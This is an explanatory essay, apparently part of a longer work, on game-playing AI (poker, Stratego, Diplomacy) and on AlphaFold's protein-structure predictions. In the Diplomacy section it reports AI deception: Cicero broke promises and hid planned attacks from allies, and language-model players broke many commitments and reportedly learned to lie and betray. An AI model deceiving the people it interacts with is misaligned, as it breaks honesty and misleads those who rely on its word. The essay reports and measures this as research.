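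So Pluribus had no theoretical guarantee, but Brown and Sandholm designed its search to make it robust. Where the search stops looking ahead, each player is allowed to continue with the program's precomputed strategy or with a version of it that leans toward folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan then scores badly because an opponent can exploit it with one of these four strategies. Throughout the 12 days, the professionals could track each player by alias and study their habits, yet the program's results stayed fairly steady. By contrast, people learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because those programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

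### How luck hides skill

A short calculation shows why these matches had to be so long. Call the typical swing in a single hand the spread, measured as a standard deviation. The average over n hands then has a standard error of spread/√n. An edge becomes statistically significant at the usual level when it is 1.96 times the standard error, which gives

hands needed ≈ (1.96 × spread ÷ edge)²

Assuming a spread of 10 big blinds per hand, proving an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand takes (19.6 ÷ 0.05)², or about 154,000 hands. One person would need more than three months to play that many at the specialists' pace against Libratus, about 1,500 hands a day each. Proving an edge of 0.147 takes only about 18,000 hands. Because the edge is squared, a player with a third of the advantage needs about nine times as many hands to prove it.

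These numbers are on the low side. A player who really has the edge would reach significance only about half the time after that many hands, and would need about twice as many for an 80% chance of reaching it. The spread can also be larger than 10 big blinds a hand. Libratus's p-value implies a spread of about 14, and the uncertainty in DeepStack's raw results implies about 24. With a spread of 24, it would take almost 900,000 hands for an edge of 0.05 to reach significance.

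Researchers can measure skill in fewer hands by removing some of the luck from the score. A method called AIVAT estimates how much each hand is worth and corrects for lucky cards and for the program's own random choices. In the DeepStack study it cut the standard deviation by 85%, so the same precision required about one forty-fourth as many hands. It also changed the ranking of individual players. Martin Sturc finished his 3,000 hands ahead of DeepStack by an average of 0.515 big blinds a hand. After the adjustment, Moravčík and colleagues estimated that he had been losing by 0.07, plus or minus 0.119. Two others who completed the match also finished ahead, but the adjusted estimates showed both of them losing.

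### Noisy results do not mean people are near the limit

In 2017, Libratus beat specialist poker players by about three times what professionals regard as a sizable margin. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it did so partly with "overbets", aggressive bets that were not then part of top-level play. The result showed that people had not been close to the best possible play. Someone watching professional poker before then might have concluded that they were, because the leading players' edges over one another were small and luck outweighed them for months at a time.

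The spread in results determines how long it takes to notice a better player, but it doesn't show how much better a player could be. Betting on coin tosses also has a large spread, and no skill is possible there. Only a stronger player or a mathematical solution of the game can show whether better play is possible. The same caution applies when skeptics cite the irreducible error in real-world predictions as a reason to expect little from superintelligence.

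In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, so even a far more intelligent machine could not expect to win a meaningful amount from it at that game. The weaker side can also win by luck when few hands are played. With an average win of 0.147 big blinds per hand and a standard deviation of 14, Libratus would be ahead after 1,000 hands only about 63% of the time.

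### Stratego and other games with hidden information

Two-player hold'em has relatively little hidden information, since a player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of private cards. In the board wargame Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. The methods used for poker were impractical with so many possibilities. DeepMind's DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), played without search and reached the level of human experts, but not that of the very best players.

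*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that surpassed the best players. It learns by self-play, and a second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces and simulates how the candidate moves would play out against each one. It then makes the moves that did well somewhat more probable and picks at random using the new probabilities, so that it stays hard to predict.

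Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, though he had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that it would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against people who came to try it. The main training run took a week on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Sokota and colleagues put the run's computing cost at about 1/500 of that of the earlier effort. *Nature* published the work on September 30, 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

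The 85% score corresponds to an Elo gap of about 300 points, far smaller than a chess engine's lead over Carlsen. But good Stratego players must randomize, which gives weaker players more wins than they would get at chess. Sokota and colleagues warn that this can narrow rating gaps.

Programs have also beaten leading players at other games with hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that the program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16–4 (p = 0.0118). Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players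 189–67 and 32–18. The second score alone would be weak evidence, because an evenly matched player would do that well about once in 30 attempts.

Sokota and colleagues also applied their techniques to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Their programs beat the previous best programs at both games, though the researchers did not test them against leading human players. Each game needed its own training. The main Stratego run took 163 million simulated games. The researchers expect the approach to be practical for strategic problems that people can simulate quickly and accurately.

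## Has a machine become superhuman at Diplomacy, where players must persuade each other?

No machine has yet been shown to be better than the best people at Diplomacy. In 2022 Cicero, a program from Facebook's parent company Meta, played at the level of a strong human player in fast online games. The common claim that AI "beat humans at Diplomacy" that year goes further than the evidence.

### The rules, with and without messages

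The board shows Europe around 1901. Seven players each run a great power, such as France or Turkey, and start with three or four of the map's 34 supply centers and one army or fleet for each. The first to control 18 centers wins. After each round of private talks, the players reveal their written orders at the same time. As Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains, a unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, ferry an army across water, or support another unit. Each unit has a strength of 1, each support adds 1, and the stronger side wins the province. There are no dice, so a player usually needs a neighbor's support to advance. But promises are not binding, and only one player can win outright.

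Diplomacy is notorious for betrayal, though *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator* (Carter, 2026) mentions a belief within the professional scene that elite players can win without lying.

Researchers distinguish two versions of Diplomacy: "full-press", in which players can discuss anything, and "no-press", in which they can signal only through their moves.

Many games end without a winner, and a common scoring rule then divides one point in proportion to the square of the number of centers each player holds. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centers, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

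### Why self-play was not enough

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker, but it works badly when a player needs allies. A program that trains only with copies of itself may settle on conventions that people don't share. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) make an analogy with language, saying that a program that learned to communicate with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. DORA, an earlier Meta program that learned from self-play alone, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

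Meta's researchers dealt with this by penalizing play that strays from human habits. In their method, called piKL, each player tries to maximize

U = u − λ × D

where u is the player's expected score, given how the others are likely to play, and D measures how far the player's strategy is from a model of human play that learned by imitating recorded games. The number λ sets how much that distance matters. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π log(π/τ) over all actions, where π is the probability that the player gives an action and τ is the probability that the human model gives it. It is zero when the two strategies match, and it grows large when a player favors actions that people hardly ever choose.

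If the opponents' play is fixed, the best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected score. For example, suppose people choose a cautious move 80% of the time and a bold move 20% of the time, and the expected score is 0.20 for the cautious move and 0.30 for the bold one.

| λ | Probability of the bold move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 |
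| 0.01 | More than 0.999 |

The larger λ is, the more the player imitates people instead of picking the better move. The program Diplodocus used a range of λ values to predict the other players and a very small value to choose its own orders, so it could anticipate human mistakes without copying them.

### The no-press tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. These are some of the results for those who played at least five games, with one standard error after each score.

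| Rank | Player | Games | Average score | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 181 |
| 2 | Human | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 162 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 152 |
| 4 | Human | 7 | 22% ± 9 | 138 |
| 32 | DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | −20 |

Diplodocus-High led the best-ranked person by only 19 Elo points. The researchers write that their error margins are too large to prove that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players, and they claim only that it plays at least at expert level. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked one of the two versions of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and each also picked one as the program they would most like to work with.

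Diplomacy involves a lot of luck, which comes from the other six players. A standard error of 4 points after 50 games implies that a single game's score typically varies by about 28 points. Showing that a player who averages 27% is better than one who averages 25% would take roughly 1,500 games from each. No Diplomacy experiment with people has included nearly that many, so a program could be slightly better than every person without anyone being able to show it.

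### How Cicero connects plans to messages

Cicero played the full game, including the exchange of messages between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, late 2022) describes it as a planning program joined to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The researchers trained the language model further on about 40,000 online games in which people had exchanged almost 13 million messages.

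On each turn, Cicero first uses piKL to predict what the other players will do, with a model of human play that takes into account the conversation so far. It then picks the orders that do best against those predictions, with a slight preference for orders that a person might choose after the same conversation. If expected scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero will play an order that people choose 1% of the time over one they choose 50% of the time as long as it raises the expected score by a little over 0.01.

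Next, Cicero selects an "intent", a set of orders for itself and for the player it is writing to. For itself, it uses the orders it currently plans to play. For the recipient, it chooses whichever orders they might plausibly play that are best for Cicero. The language model turns this intent into a message, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

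In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will retreat and pulls back its own forces. If England replies with hostility, Cicero attacks. If England agrees but asks it to empty two provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

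Finally, filters discard bad messages. One group of classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a small test. Another filter blocks messages that do not fit the plan, and a third blocks messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for instance by warning a player of an attack. Experts judged that 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages agreed with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that received neither the plan nor the state of the board.

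### The 40 online games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

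Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score in its games, about 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3%. That is a fairer comparison than "more than double the human average". The scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's high score lowers the average of the other six players to about 12.4%. Cicero was clearly better than the typical league player, but at least one regular ranked above it, and the league was not made up of the world's best players.

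The games were also short, and players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which limited how much they could accomplish by talking. Bakhtin and colleagues admit that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its own plans or were strategic blunders, and they suspect that time pressure helped Cicero escape notice. They expect longer negotiations to be harder.

Meta claimed only "human-level performance" at Diplomacy. Dharna and colleagues cite one of Meta's 2022 Diplomacy papers as an example of superhuman performance "as measured against top professionals", but neither the Cicero paper nor the Diplodocus paper makes that claim.

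### Did Cicero win by tactics or by persuasion?

A good tactician could do well at Diplomacy without being especially persuasive. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate tactical skill from persuasiveness in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. Three of the copies could send messages and the other four could not. In some games the three wrote normally, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent messages picked at random from old games. The kind of message hardly mattered. The best kind was worth 0.2 supply centers more than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centers.

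This shows that Cicero gains little by talking to itself, but talking could still help against people, who may well turn on a neighbor who sends them nonsense.

For the second experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited people from Diplomacy forums to play 24 games with ten-minute turns. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, 99 of the 168 in total. Cicero won 20 games, and the researchers conclude that its strategy is superhuman. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games, and luck alone would produce at least 20 wins only about once in a hundred tries. This is good evidence that Cicero was better than these opponents, but the experiment did not test it against a full table of the strongest players.

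To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiations began. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then played a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%.

In this experiment, unlike in 2022, everyone knew that programs were playing. People soon learned to recognize them and may have ignored advice they would have taken from a person, so the experiment probably understates how persuasive Cicero was when nobody suspected it. Still, both experiments suggest that Cicero's main strength was choosing good moves. Diplodocus, which could not send messages, earned about the same share of the points in its own tournament as Cicero did in the league, although its opponents could not send messages either.

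Messages seem to matter when people play each other. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) analyzed 4,000 games between people and found that the way they negotiated helped predict who would do well on the next turn and at the end of the game. Discussing specific moves, building rapport and offering reassurance were the most predictive. This is a correlation, and good negotiators may also be better at tactics.

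### Did Cicero deceive people?

Cicero's developers wrote that they had made its messages "largely honest and helpful". In *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, Cross (2026) accuses Cicero of making promises it never meant to keep and dropping allies when that was most useful.

The design explains how both descriptions can be partly true. Cicero based its messages about the current turn on the orders it was planning, so most of them were accurate when it sent them. But it kept replanning, and a later conversation could lead it to break an earlier promise. Promises about future turns were even less reliable, because Cicero based them on a model of what people tend to do rather than on a plan of its own. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them. The filter that protected Cicero's expected score could also stop it from mentioning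 an attack, which misled an ally by omission.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments by comparing what players had agreed to do with the orders they submitted. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.8% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% for people's messages to each other. These figures are rough because only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real.

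The people in these games had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of the messages from other people. Their suspicions are poor evidence, though, because they were right about only five of the 162 messages they suspected from other people. They also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5% of their own messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of those to people.

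By these measures, Cicero was less deceptive than its human opponents, but an ally could not rely on its word. Its design made it less likely to lie about the current turn but did little to make it keep its promises.

### Language models take up the game

Cicero needed a special design and a huge collection of human games. Later programs such as Richelieu and DipLLM also relied on training for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) got ordinary language models to play full-press games without any such training by describing the board in text and listing the legal moves.

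Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. A player who survived until 1925 without winning got 25 points plus one for each supply center, and a winner got extra points for finishing early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2, Kimi-K2 scored 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, a mistake experienced players rarely make.

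These scores measure how well a model beats a weak program, and they depend heavily on the model's instructions. When the researchers told Devstral-Small to play aggressively, its wins as France rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. Negotiation did not always help the stronger player. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages the gap shrank to 0.65 points, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it less likely to take their territory.

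In a sample of eight games for each of four language models, the average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages. The models probably broke some promises through incompetence, since they broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit, and support orders were also the ones they most often got wrong. After running a public contest between leading models in June 2025, Every reported that the most successful ones had learned to lie and betray.

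More recent work trains language models on the game. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a model's behavior changes as it learns full-press Diplomacy by trial and error. An automated analysis of the training games suggested that the model gave fewer invalid orders and collapsed early less often as it trained.

None of these experiments tested a language model against expert human players, and as of December 2026 no such match seems to have been published. The models in the 2025 study are also well behind today's best. Outside games, AI systems have out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), so persuasion may no longer be the weak point it was for Cicero. But a Diplomacy player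 has to persuade people who know it is trying to win at their expense and who will remember next turn whether it kept its word.

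## In what sense is AlphaFold superhuman, and what did it change in biology?

Nobody can work out a protein's shape from its amino acids unaided, so there is no human champion to compare AlphaFold with. Researchers instead judge it against other software and laboratory measurements. In a 2020 test, it was far more accurate than all other software, and its predictions for most single proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It is much weaker at several related tasks that matter more for medicine.

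### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain, typically of a few hundred amino acids of 20 kinds, that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. A prediction program takes the order of the amino acids and returns positions for the atoms. Biologists can read the order cheaply from DNA, but measuring a shape usually takes months or years in a laboratory. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), scientists then knew 180 million amino acid sequences but had measured only about 170,000 structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that even among human proteins, only 35% had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, and many entries covered just a fragment.

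Physics determines a protein's shape, so a computer could in principle simulate the folding. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) explains why this has not worked well. A chain of 100 amino acids that tried shapes at random would take about 10^52 years to find the right one, yet most small proteins fold within seconds. Simulations of the forces between atoms have folded only proteins of about 10 to 80 amino acids.

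Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years. The organizers collect unpublished protein structures that laboratories have just measured or are about to measure, and release only the sequences. Research teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

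The main score is called GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and check how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its measured position. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it,

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometer, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 83.75.

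A score of 100 is very unlikely because the experimental measurements also contain errors. CASP's co-founder John Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment, while Bouatta and colleagues put the threshold at 95.

### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2, the version that won in 2020, starts by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lining up their sequences. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and one with a negative charge. If a mutation makes the first one negative, they repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless another mutation makes the second one positive. Over many generations, the two positions tend to change together, even if they are far apart on the chain. *Starting at Go* describes how researchers turned to this kind of evidence around 2010, after it became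 clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy.

A neural network then works on two tables, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The first table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The second has an entry for every pair of positions, or 40,000 entries for a protein of 200 amino acids. The tables pass through 48 blocks of the network, and each block uses each table to update the other.

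The pair table has to describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A cannot be more than 11 from C. The network updates each pair using the other two sides of such triangles, which helps it predict distances that are consistent with each other.

The next part of the network places the atoms. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. It lets the chain break at this stage so that it can more easily adjust one part of the protein without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. The network sometimes finds the right structure early, but for ORF8, a coronavirus protein, it changed its prediction several times and needed nearly all of its steps.

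AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, this score had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy, so biologists can usually tell which parts of a prediction to distrust.

During training, the program compared its predictions with measured structures. It lined up the two structures on one amino acid at a time, measured how far each atom was from its true position, and took

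error = average of min(distance, cap)

over all these alignments and atoms. The cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. Jumper and colleagues also had a trained network predict about 350,000 proteins of unknown structure. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on these together with the measured ones, which improved accuracy considerably. This resembles self-play in that the program produced some of its own training material, though it still depended on laboratory measurements.

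### AlphaFold 3 and later systems

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It depends less than AlphaFold 2 on comparing related sequences. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the overview of the 2024 contest, reports that it was a modest improvement on AlphaFold 2 for proteins. Other groups have since built their own systems. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) describes an open atlas of predicted structures made with one of them, ESMFold2.

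General-purpose models can now attempt protein structure prediction too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested AI agents that write and run their own code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, whereas AlphaFold's confidence scores are one of its strengths.

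### How large was the lead in 2020?

AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 contest, CASP14, was 92.4 over all proteins and 87.0 in the hardest category, proteins with no detectable similarity to any known structure. Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Another team scored higher on only four of the 96 targets, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

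AlphaFold 2 beat the runner-up by 25 points on the hardest proteins, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). The first AlphaFold had led by about six points in 2018. On moderately difficult proteins, other teams' best scores were typically about 75, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

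AlphaFold 2 scored above 90, the level CASP's organizers consider competitive with experiment, on about two-thirds of the targets. It scored below 70 on five, but errors in its predictions may not explain all five low scores. Three of the five proteins were parts of larger complexes, where neighboring molecules can change a protein's shape, and the contestants had not received full details of those neighbors. Laboratories had determined the structures of the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and NMR structures tend to agree less well with predictions. For one of these two, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

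"Levels of AGI" puts AlphaFold in its top category, for systems that outperform every person. That is correct, but an unaided person would predict protein structures so badly that many earlier programs would qualify too. Comparing AlphaFold with experiments is more informative. It is far faster and cheaper than experiments and sometimes as accurate, but it was trained on their results, and experiments are needed to check its predictions.

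### Did humans plateau at 40%?

Bouatta and colleagues report that the best median score in the hardest category of the 2016 protein-folding contest was about 40. That score was for software, not humans, and it does not mean that 40% of the predictions were right. Some defenders of superintelligence appear to draw on it when they say that humans plateaued at about 40% accuracy in protein folding and AlphaFold then reached 90%.

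Other measures of the same contest's results are higher. The best predictions from any team for each of the hardest proteins averaged 52.9 in 2016, according to CASP's own record. Proteins with close relatives of known structure were much easier, and the best predictions for the easiest of them already scored near 90. AlphaFold 2's score of 87 is the one to compare with 40, because its 92.4 also covers easy proteins.

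Progress in protein structure prediction more or less stalled in the late 2000s and early 2010s, but it resumed before DeepMind entered. Between 2014 and 2016, accuracy on proteins with known relatives improved more than it had in the previous ten years. The first AlphaFold then raised the median score for the hardest category to 58.9 in 2018. AlphaFold 2's jump of about 28 points in two years was extraordinary, but it came after several years of faster progress.

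For much of CASP's history, teams whose members adjusted the predictions did better than automatic servers, so the earlier scores partly reflect what experts could achieve with the software of the time. Those experts were far from the limit of what anyone could predict from the available data, and the years of slow progress did not show how much room was left for improvement. Defenders of superintelligence can fairly cite this.

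### What the 2024 and 2026 contests found

By CASP16 in 2024, predictions of single proteins had little room left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one contestant got the overall fold right for every target. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also call the problem largely solved. Large proteins remain harder. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins for which no contestant reached a score of 90, 18 came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids. The best individual entrant was an automatic server, which did slightly better than AlphaFold 3.

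The organizers of CASP17, the 2026 contest, wrote that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau" and concentrated on tasks where current methods fail, including immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and flexible structures (CASP 2026). The CASP17 results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers. The rankings do not show how close the predictions came to the measured structures, so they cannot establish whether the plateau is over.

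### Where the accuracy stops

A prediction can be wrong even where AlphaFold assigns it high confidence. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared predictions with the original data from 102 X-ray experiments. Many fitted the data remarkably well. Others, including some with very high confidence, had distorted shapes or misplaced side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. The median difference between a prediction and the measured structure was about 1.0 ångström, while two measurements of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by about 0.6. The paper recommends treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and checking important details by experiment.

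AlphaFold normally predicts one shape, but many proteins switch between several, and some regions have no fixed shape. CASP16 included ten targets with more than one shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and predictors produced an accurate structure of a previously unknown shape for only one. In another test, entrants had to predict the range of positions taken by a flexible six-amino-acid link between two parts of a bacterial protein. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of laboratory data used to judge them.

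Single mutations are difficult for a related reason. One changed amino acid can ruin a protein, but it barely alters the family of related sequences AlphaFold works from. *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability and function* (Pak et al., 2023) compared the change in AlphaFold's confidence scores after a mutation with the measured change in the protein's stability, and found very weak or no correlation.

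AlphaFold 2 is less accurate at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. An antibody and its target have not evolved together over millions of years, so related sequences contain little information about where the two touch. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* gives this lack of shared evolution as a reason for the lower accuracy. The most successful team at CASP16 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and still got poor scores on three of the eight immune complexes.

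Drug designers need to know how a small molecule binds to a protein. The drug companies Roche and Idorsia gave CASP16 unpublished data on 228 such pairs. AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecules better than any contestant, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest 1 ångström as a realistic limit on error for a chemist deciding what to make next, so about half the predictions were good enough. The cases were fairly easy, though, because the proteins were well-known drug targets. Their overview also cites a separate study in which accuracy fell dramatically for unfamiliar complexes.

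Chemists also need to know how strongly a molecule binds, which the contestants predicted badly. The best rank correlation between predicted and measured strength (Kendall's τ) was 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the best method would put two randomly chosen molecules in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions did not improve when the organizers gave the contestants the measured structures, so even a perfect structure predictor would have left this problem unsolved.

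Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested more directly whether such programs have learned physics, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025). They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and altered the pocket where ATP sits. In one version they replaced the pocket's amino acids with the smallest kind, which removed most of what holds ATP in place, and in another they filled the pocket with bulky ones. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still tended to put ATP in the old position, sometimes with atoms overlapping. A program that had learned the forces involved should have moved it. Evolution would hardly produce such drastic changes, so the result doesn't show that ordinary predictions are inaccurate, but it is a good reason to distrust these programs on unfamiliar chemistry.

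RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, shows how much AlphaFold's success depended on data. At CASP16, neural networks predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and almost every prediction was poor unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is probably mainly because there are far fewer measured RNA structures to learn from than protein structures. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

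### How structural biologists adapted

The teams that predicted structures had to change the most. Before 2020, many expected to need physics-based refinement to turn a rough prediction into an accurate one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in the 2020 overview that this was apparently wrong, since no refined model came close to AlphaFold 2's direct output. Most competitors rebuilt their methods around AlphaFold. By 2024 they were looking for small gains by giving it better sequence alignments, running it thousands of times, or combining it with physics-based methods.

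Experimenters kept measuring structures, but AlphaFold made some of the work easier. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but loses part of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule. Researchers usually recover it by starting from a similar known structure, and they can now start from a prediction instead. AlphaFold 2's models helped laboratories solve four structures during the 2020 contest. One was a protein that the team of Andrei Lupas, a contest assessor, had been unable to solve for nearly a decade. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes the models as often almost indistinguishable from experimental structures.

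The protein structures that laboratories supply to CASP have changed too. In 2020, 42 of 52 target structures came from X-ray crystallography and seven from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules and suits large complexes. In 2024, 48 of 101 came from crystallography and 49 from cryo-electron microscopy. AlphaFold may have encouraged researchers to move on to complexes, but the microscopes had been improving for years, and CASP's organizers choose targets partly for difficulty.

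The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies science policy, provides better evidence on output. It estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Productive laboratories may also have been quicker to adopt the program, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the estimate provides no evidence that prediction has put experimenters out of work. Hassabis reports that more than three million researchers use the free database of AlphaFold's predictions, which covers about 200 million proteins.

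Funding for testing predictions has been less secure. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025), Moult told the news site STAT in July 2025 that Google DeepMind, whose program had transformed CASP, would make a one-time gift to support the contest for about 12 months.

Many researchers now work on the reverse problem of designing a new protein to do a particular job. In October 2026, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source model that outperforms earlier ones on difficult designs. But researchers still have to make the proteins to see whether they work. A contest that began in China in September will test at least 5,000 AI-designed proteins in the laboratory, as Jiang (2026) reports in *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动*. Gathering training data also requires more experiments, and OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 complexes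 of proteins and small molecules within five years.

### From a structure to a drug

A protein's structure helps with only some of the steps toward a medicine. Researchers must first find a protein whose activity affects the disease, then a molecule that changes that activity. The molecule has to reach the right tissue and stay there long enough to work without poisoning the patient. Companies test it in animals, then check its safety in a small group of people and its effectiveness in larger trials. The process usually takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

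Suppose a drug project would take 12 years, including one spent measuring the target's structure. An instant and perfect prediction would shorten it to 11 years, a saving of about 8%. It would save no time if someone had already measured the structure, as is often true of popular drug targets. A structure could be worth more if it led to a better molecule or opened up a target that nobody could work on before, but the molecule would still have to go through trials.

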